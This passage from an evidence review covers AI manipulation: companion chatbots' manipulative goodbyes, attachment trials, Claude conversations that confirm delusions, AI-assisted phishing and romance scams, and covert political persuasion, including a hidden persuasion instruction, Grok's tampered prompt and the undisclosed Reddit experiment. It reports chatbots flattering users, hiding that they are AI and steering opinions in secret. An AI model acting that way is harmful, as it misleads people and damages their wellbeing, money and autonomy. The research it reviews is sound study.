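Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The paper describes the largest effect as up to a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the baseline averaged only a fifth of a message. The most effective tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds. The researchers had paid the participants and told them to say goodbye, so they may have had less reason to hurry than someone who needed to leave.

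The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages but did not keep them there much longer. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, with some reassuring the chatbot. When the chatbot had claimed to grab the user's arm, a third of users reacted with discomfort or hostility.

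Politeness and curiosity are sensible responses to another person. A friend who says "one more thing" at the door usually has something to say, and may be hurt if nobody waits to hear it. The companion's message exploits this expectation. The hint had the same effect after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so the effect did not depend on a bond.

The risk of losing customers would discourage a company from using some of these tactics. Replies that expressed need or refused to let the user go raised the intention to quit by more than 20 points. But the hint kept people longest, and although users recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, they were not detectably more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it.

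De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative farewells come from developers' instructions, training or something else. The apps did not favour the tactic that worked best, which is weak evidence against someone having optimised them for effectiveness. Some of the apps also let users create characters, and a companion that grabs someone's arm sounds like a character from romantic fiction, so the chatbots may be imitating such fiction. Training can change how a chatbot says goodbye. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye more often when the company rewarded heart reactions, and a reward for longer conversations might teach a chatbot to say it less often. Without the companies' training records, the audit cannot show whether anyone intended the manipulative farewells.

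### Attachment over days and weeks

A larger concern than an extra minute of conversation is that people might keep returning to a chatbot that does them little good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in a trial with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

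The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that made the model behave as if it wanted a relationship. They produced five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern as the model ran. The versions ranged from the coldest, which was formal and distant, to the warmest, which joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and confided in the user.

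In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But their attachment grew, as measured by weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, fastest with the warm ones, and averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. Over the same period, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot. At the end of the month, users of the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

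Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which "wanting" something can separate from "liking" it. They have reasonable evidence for a mild version of this effect, but the comparison suggests a more dramatic one. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people often feel sad when a pleasant routine ends. When the researchers offered everyone extra time to say goodbye, 44% accepted, with no detectable difference overall between the warm and cold versions of the chatbot.

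In the study, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some people would land in this group by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into the group. When the conversations were also about personal problems, there was about one more for every 11.

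In the trial, warm versions of the AI briefly improved people's mood after each conversation, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social contact. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics (0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with a second group, who had only one conversation, suggests that this difference arose because the political discussions helped rather than because the personal ones hurt. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups. Someone who talks with a companion for hours a day might also respond differently from a volunteer who does so for ten minutes.

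The researchers set the level of warmth themselves, so the trial doesn't show why commercial chatbots are warm. One possible cause is that developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, which is when the warm versions had their largest advantage. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. People in the trial liked moderate warmth best, and the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from the unadjusted Llama model to that level. Companies may also have chosen warmth deliberately, since several now let users pick a friendlier or more businesslike personality.

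In the four-week trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to users' attachment, although it led them to see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) looked at personalisation more closely. In that study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to the previous conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire that the person had filled in, and the third had no information about them.

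People felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice as the week went on, whichever version they used. Those with a personalised version were less receptive to its advice on the first day, by about 0.4 standard deviations, perhaps because it seemed too familiar. This agrees with the British political trial, where profiles of the listener made a chatbot only slightly more persuasive.

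Memory may have led people to give away more than they noticed. The number of personal details they disclosed grew faster with the chatbot with memory, but they did not report opening up more than the others did. In a test at the end of the week, they were no more likely to accept its impossible suggestions, but they accepted slightly more of its plausible ones.

After five days, participants who had used the version with memory or the version without information were also less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose chatbot had the questionnaire were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't separate the effect of talking with one from the effect of answering the same questions twice. The trial isn't evidence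 of design or emergence either, because the researchers decided what information each version had.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey of existing users in which frequent users were more attached to their chatbot. Attachment was associated with greater wellbeing but also with a less clear sense of self. Lonely people also tend to be more attached, but they may have sought out a chatbot because they were lonely. *Generative Confidants* (2026) notes that people have mourned companions that changed after a software upgrade, and that users complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. A company that makes its chatbot less endearing can therefore expect protests from the people most attached to it.

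### How often real conversations go wrong

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Unlike in a trial, researchers did not choose the topics or monitor people's welfare. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions used language models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

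Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At the researchers' illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 a day. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

The rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

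The researchers looked for evidence of actual harm as well as the potential for it. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in some cases had acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say that it didn't sound like them and they regretted sending it. This evidence comes closer to showing harm by people's own standards than most evidence from products does. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out.

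The ratings are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, and moderate and severe are one level apart. The initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted.

Distorted beliefs usually came from Claude agreeing with something the user already thought. The next most common source was false precision, such as a confident estimate of something nobody could know. Fabrication was less common, so a safeguard that only checks for fabricated facts would miss much of the problem. In most of the patterns, the user sought confirmation and the claims grew as the conversation went on.

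Users gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, so training on those ratings could encourage more such conversations. Using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies might not prevent this, because the one the researchers tested sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people were giving feedback.

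This evidence shows an incentive that could lead to exploitation, but it does not show that exploitation occurred. Some people may want to hand over a difficult decision, as they might to a doctor or a trusted friend, and a good rating may mean they were glad they did.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

The most troubling conversations in the Claude data resemble press reports of people whose delusions deepened as they talked with a chatbot. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. These ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and Claude seldom challenged the story consistently or suggested professional help. In another group, Claude assured users that they were prophets or divine beings.

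Similar accounts about ChatGPT have appeared in the press. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone article on people whose delusions the chatbot had reinforced, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* responds to a New York Times report on users who spiralled after asking it questions. Some families have blamed chatbots for deaths. De Freitas and colleagues cite a mother who believes a Character.ai chatbot was responsible for her son's suicide, and Cheng and colleagues cite coverage of a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. These are allegations, and a lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death.

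Chatbots sometimes confirm delusional beliefs, and the Claude data contain signs that some users then acted on those beliefs. It is not established whether a chatbot has made someone delusional who would otherwise have stayed well, or how often chatbots make an existing illness worse.

Conversations with a chatbot may contribute to a person's illness or result from it. A person who is becoming unwell may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend the night asking a chatbot to confirm their suspicions. The transcript would look much the same whether the conversations started the illness, worsened it or only reflected it.

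Chatbots also have so many users that journalists could find hundreds of harrowing cases of delusion even if chatbots had no effect. If 1 person in 10,000 developed delusions for the first time each year, with or without chatbots, that would be 50,000 people among 500 million users. Many of them would probably discuss their beliefs with the chatbot they already used. Journalists would also be unlikely to hear from people whom a chatbot had persuaded to see a doctor.

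The timing doesn't settle the question either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that the April 2025 update made matters much worse, but notes that the reports began earlier and that nobody knew how common such cases were.

There are still good reasons to suspect that chatbots contribute to delusions. In the experiments on flattery, a single conversation made ordinary people more certain that they were right, and the Bayesian model shows how a long series of agreeable replies could lead even a perfect reasoner to false beliefs. But the experiments concerned everyday disputes, and the model's users were simulated. If agreeable chatbots do deepen delusions, the most likely cause is sycophancy that emerged in training, since none of these accounts shows that a developer intended its chatbot to encourage delusions.

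Chatbot companies could find out more than anyone else, because they already give different versions of a model to different users before a launch. They could compare how often an agreeable version and a more critical one confirm a delusion. If the rate were 0.076% with one version and twice that with the other, about 31,000 conversations with each, all from different people, would usually be enough to detect the difference. Finding out whether more people became ill would take far more users, and health information that the companies don't normally have.

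## AI in fraud and impersonation: trials and case reports

Fraud is deliberate, whereas chatbots may have learned to flatter without anyone intending it. Nobody disputes that fraud harms its victims, but it is harder to establish whether AI makes scams more convincing or just cheaper to run, and how much of the money lost to fraud was lost because of AI.

### Habits that scams rely on

Scams tend to rely on a few predictable habits. People defer to authority, so scammers pose as banks, employers or the police. People hurry to meet a deadline, which leaves less time to check. They feel they should return a favour (reciprocity), and after taking a small step they are more willing to take a larger one (commitment).

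A romance-baiting scam exploits several reasoning errors. A stranger befriends the victim over weeks of messages, then recommends an investment. The fake investment platform shows rising profits and often lets the victim withdraw a little money. The victim invests more, and when they try to withdraw it, the scammers demand made-up taxes and fees. Someone who has already put in $50,000 may well pay another $5,000 in the hope of getting it back.

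Experiments that sent harmless imitation scams to real inboxes support some of this, and *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises several. In nine test emails to about 62,000 staff of a British public body, cues of authority and urgency worked, although staff said they judged emails by whether the sender was genuine. In a test on 7,225 American students, an email threatening their course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions. Appeals to consistency had no effect on another 2,624 students, but a single email gives a scammer little chance to build commitment.

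Scammers also lie, and a lie can deceive someone who makes no reasoning error. The AI trials that counted clicks or compliance did not separate the effect of lies from the effect of exploiting reasoning errors, so they measured only how well the scams worked overall.

### Phishing emails

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, then wrote and sent that person an email. The information it found was accurate and useful for 88% of targets.

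Researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email. Ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of recipients, an email written by human experts from 54%, fully automated AI emails from 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked from 56%.

The study had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a 25-percentage-point difference between the AI and the experts in either direction. Clicking a link is also weak evidence of a mistake. The experts' email invited students to join a research project, and a student who opens such a link to read more has not yet lost anything.

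An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), found click rates of 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 69% to 79% for emails designed with an expert method. AI seems to have caught up within about a year, but the experts' rate was also much lower in the later study, so something besides the AI had changed.

The 2024 result may have been cited more widely than a sample of 101 justifies. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI phishing, quotes an industry report in which AI-enabled campaigns got clicks from up to 54% of recipients and traditional ones from about 12%. Both figures match those from the 2024 experiment, which suggests that the industry report took them from there.

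Click rates were far lower in a test with older adults. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email sent. One email offered free coffee at a charity event, a much less personal approach than citing someone's research. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them cautious. Nobody received a human-written scam for comparison, so the test shows that AI-written emails can get older people to click, but not that they work better than human-written ones.

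Newer studies have mostly asked people for their opinions of emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-generated emails based on public social media posts less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails and, on average, less suspicious than the harmless emails shown alongside them. However, people reading emails for a survey have no money at stake and no other work to do.

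### Voices and week-long conversations

People are also poor at recognising artificial voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners heard the openings of scam calls, some recorded by people and some generated by a commercial text-to-speech system. They did worse than chance at telling the two apart. The clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds and did not imitate anyone the listeners knew, so the study is weak evidence of how often a cloned voice would fool a relative during a real call.

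The most detailed evidence on long scams comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, mostly by text message and from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Nobody described a scam run entirely by AI, and senior staff still took over to extract the money.

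The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person, and the other was a system, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing mistakes and delays and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the AI more, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive".

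This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Professional scammers have months of practice and can face violence if they miss their targets. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may simply have preferred the productivity tool. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Even so, the AI kept up a false identity for a week, and volunteers sent it well over half of their messages.

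People also give up much less by installing an app than by handing over their savings. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) comes closer to fraud by testing whether language models will run a known marketplace scam, in which a seller collects a delivery fee for goods that never arrive. It measures how often the buyer pays and how much. Measuring payments matters because a model can seem to follow a scammer's instructions throughout a conversation without ever taking the money.

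### Reported losses

Official statistics record real losses but are a poor measure of AI's role in them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first to count those related to AI. It recorded 22,364 such complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
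|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as fake payment requests from a boss) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the overall average. Most of that difference arises because investment scams, the costliest common type, make up a larger share of AI-related complaints. Among romance scams, the average loss was lower when the complaint mentioned AI (about $30,000 compared with $40,000).

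The true share could be much higher than 4%, because victims often cannot tell that a message or voice came from AI. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses demonstrates this. But the gap would be just as large if most of those scams involved no AI. The count could also include scams that didn't use AI, since a victim might mention AI only because the fake investment was in an AI company. According to industry figures quoted in *SoK*, 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use, but AI could still account for a small share of losses because most phishing emails earn nothing.

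Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not show how much of the loss AI caused. If a scammer uses a chatbot to translate a message that a bilingual colleague would otherwise have translated, the victim might have lost the same amount without the chatbot.

The trend in total losses doesn't show whether AI has increased fraud. Losses reported to the FBI more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and then took three years to double again. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, recorded $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, up from just over $12 billion a year earlier. One of its officials attributed part of the rise to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. She added that reported losses are only a fraction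 of the real total.

Reported losses from voice cloning are small, despite the attention it gets. Victims told the FBI they had lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

### What AI companies see

AI companies can see how scammers use their products, which victims and police usually cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably based in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers then used human workers and automated messages to press the men to complete a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment than the last. The series was designed to exploit people's tendency to stay committed to something after taking small first steps.

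A second group posed as lawyers who could recover money for scam victims, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate its messages. In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian network that, in its messages, promised guaranteed returns, demanded secrecy and urged people to act before invented bonuses expired.

These reports establish that criminals use AI to exploit familiar habits, but not that AI made the criminals more successful. OpenAI judged that the way a scam reached its targets contributed significantly to its success, regardless of how much AI it used, and thought targeted adverts were a key reason the dating scam got responses. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had found that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The dating scam may have earned thousands of dollars a day, but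 that estimate comes from the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify.

A company also sees only what happens on its own systems, and publishes only some of that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a case about a network of fake dating apps. The report says that its cases were selected because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical.

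### Cheaper attempts or better ones

AI could increase fraud by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by making attempts cheaper. The 2024 phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136, so a click is worth about $3.20. They valued a scammer's time at $5.47 an hour, an average Russian wage, and estimated that a person needs 30 minutes to research and write a personalised email.

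| | Email written by a person | Email written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 54% | 54% |
| Average income per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost per email | $2.74 | $0.14 |
| Average profit per email | −$1.01 | $1.58 |
| Click rate needed to break even | 86% | 4.4% |

Here AI turns a loss into a profit without fooling a larger share of people. Even if every recipient clicked, the human-written email would earn only 45 cents. The AI emails would still break even with less than a tenth of their clicks. At these prices, the emails to older adults, with a click rate of 4.5%, would have roughly broken even.

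But the calculation probably exaggerates the saving. It assumes 30 minutes of work for every human-written email, but the experts in the experiment wrote one email and sent it to their whole group. If that time is spread over 25 recipients, each human email costs about 11 cents, slightly less than an AI one. AI saves the most money when every message has to be different. The calculation also takes its 2.35% conversion rate from legitimate marketing, and it omits both the work of turning a click into a payment and the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at about $16,000. A scammer would need to target roughly 10,000 people to recover that cost.

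An AI uses computing power for every reply, so long conversations add to its cost. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to fully automating scams, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. That could change as AI prices fall or as police close more of the compounds where these workers are held.

Current evidence that AI lowers the cost of some fraud attempts is stronger than the evidence that it raises the success rate. Cheaper attempts can still do a lot of harm, because scammers can target people who were not worth the effort before. Losses may not grow as fast as the number of messages, though, since many messages will reach the same people, who may become more suspicious.

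### Defences that use AI

AI can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, and it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that the filter would be practical. A filter that wrongly flags one legitimate email in 20 would have about a 40% chance of passing that test, but would wrongly flag about five emails a day for someone who gets 100 legitimate ones. Scammers can run their messages through the same models and rewrite them until they pass.

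Filters that examine text have more trouble with romance scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular filters on romance-baiting conversations, and none detected any. A single message, such as a question about someone's day, can be harmless, and the fraud becomes apparent only from the whole conversation or the payment. Payment checks can work no matter how convincing the messages were. One of the older adults who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

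Other systems could warn people during a call. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated scam call from a supposed prosecutor's office, with or without AI alerts. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the call might be a scam, which would make them more wary than most real victims.

A different approach is to waste scammers' time. The British phone company O2 built Daisy, an AI "granny" that keeps scammers talking. In *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of volunteers who do this to technical-support scammers, one participant dreamed of having 30 such bots running at all times. This works best while scammers depend on human labour, because a worker talking to Daisy cannot talk to a victim. Against an automated scammer, it would waste only computing power, and the defender would have to pay for computing too.

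## Political persuasion outside the laboratory

A scam can make money even if only one target in a thousand falls for it, but a political campaign has to change many votes. In the laboratory trials, researchers paid people to discuss politics with chatbots, which changed their opinions easily. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran a British trial, warned that people might not choose to have such long and demanding conversations in ordinary life. But everyday use could also make a chatbot more persuasive, because people may trust an assistant they use every day, and it has many chances to persuade them.

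### Eight weeks with a quietly biased chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot under conditions much closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it through paid tasks such as planning a trip, and those who already used AI could bring their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, and paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

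In the covert group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It had to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, then add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against each person's view of UBI.

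The researchers picked UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a plausible range from zero to 0.069. That is about as much as campaign advertisements change opinions of a candidate. The single overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, roughly ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum. On that measure, the overt chatbot changed 21 votes in 100, and the covert one changed about 1 in 100, which could easily be due to chance.

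### Why the hidden instruction did so little

Most of the covert group heard very little about UBI. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of their conversations, or roughly twice per person in eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news summaries and suggested conversations about money, which raised the share to 60% by the end. If the mentions had been spread evenly, nearly 90% would have seen at least one. Some people must therefore have seen several while many saw none.

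A small average could hide a strong effect on the people who did hear the argument. To check, the researchers counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, leaving out those where its remarks about UBI were too hedged. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only these additional people, the average effect on them was about 0.068 SD (0.034 divided by 0.51), still less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

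Hearing more arguments did not shift people's opinions more either. The researchers replayed people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Each argument may have contained too little to persuade people. The sentences that named UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the overt one. In the laboratory trials, the number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion, and a passing remark has room for only one or two.

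The effect of the covert arguments may also have faded before it was measured. Among people who gave the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them in the 24 hours before the final survey, the average effect was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure, though those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately afterwards. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it after seeing how small the covert effect was. In the trial against expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had faded within months, so the tenfold gap partly reflects the difference in when the effects were measured.

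An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction works better when people discuss the subject properly. The researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. It followed a hidden instruction to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 SD at the time and 0.10 SD three weeks later, and the difference was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

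| What people experienced | Effect on opinions | Change in "votes" for a $1,500 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Covert chatbot, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 SD | 1 pp |
| Covert chatbot, people who received an argument | 0.068 SD | – |
| Covert chatbot, with social media as the set topic | 0.17 SD | – |
| One overt conversation about UBI | 0.36 SD | 21 pp |

Even these brief remarks made people slightly more suspicious. On five-point scales, the covert group agreed more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also less inclined to recommend it (0.13) or keep using it (0.14). But they reported trusting it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, so the harm to a company might be small. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could persuade more people only by raising politics more often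 or arguing harder, and that either would make the company easier to catch.

Several aspects of the trial probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Attitudes to UBI are easier to move than attitudes to abortion or a presidential candidate, the payments encouraged people to keep talking, and the researchers added features to steer them towards economics. Other aspects could have made it harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they neither trained the model to persuade nor fed it biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. The chatbot also argued against everyone's existing view, whereas a real campaign could put much of its effort into getting its own supporters to vote.

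The trial did not test whether the covert chatbot exploited a reasoning error. People who took its remarks as neutral information were making the usual assumption that an assistant has no agenda. To measure the effect of this assumption, the researchers would have needed another group to see the same remarks from a chatbot that disclosed its aim.

### When a company changes what its chatbot says

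A much cruder attempt at steering took place in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. The behaviour lasted a few hours.

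SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, but xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), said that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

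The steering was deliberate, although xAI denied having approved it. The incident shows how easily one person can change what a widely used chatbot says, but it doesn't show that anyone came to believe the claims. Users noticed almost immediately because the remarks were so out of place.

A slant within relevant answers is harder to notice. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that the background information Grok generated about claims on abortion leaned pro-life. The researchers removed Grok's guidelines one at a time and traced the slant to a single one. Without it, they could no longer detect any bias.

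A slanted source can also influence people who never consult it directly. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with about 885,000 articles written by the company's language model. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). In the paper's opening example, both Wikipedia and Grokipedia report that the governor of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The description may well be true, and a reader would have little reason to question it.

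Outsiders can look for such slants because any argument a chatbot uses to persuade someone must appear in its replies. An auditor can ask the same questions every week and check whether the answers change. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method of detecting ideological instructions on a version of Grok 4's published prompt that the researchers had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long commercial prompts as well as short artificial ones. Auditing is harder when the chatbot argues a different side to each user, as it did in the UBI trial.

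### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

People who don't control a chatbot can still use one to write posts under false names. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view, even partly. The researchers ran more than 30 accounts without telling users that an AI was writing the replies.

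According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 draft replies to each post, another model chose the best one, and the account posted it after a delay that made the timing look natural. Some replies were based only on the post. Others also used a model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

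Personalised replies received deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Human users' replies received them about 3% of the time. As in the British trial, using information about the reader made the replies only slightly more persuasive.

These rates are less impressive than they look. The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the rest later disappeared from the forum. If people who were not persuaded deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. Counting every missing post as a failure would cut the AI's average from about 15% to about 7%, which is still above the human rate. The human rate also includes replies that people wrote in a few seconds. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with the forum's most successful members, and the personalised version did better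 than 98% of them. But those members chose which posts to answer, while the experiment assigned posts to the AI.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticises the lack of controls for bots, trolls and the forum's reward system. Users also award deltas publicly, on a forum built around awarding them, and nobody checked whether people still held their new views a week later.

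The experiment drew far more criticism for its ethics. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users had not consented, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent. The moderators said that the team had started personalising replies without a further ethics review.

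The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, though it considered the risks to users minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The researchers decided not to publish the full study, and the university's ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly.

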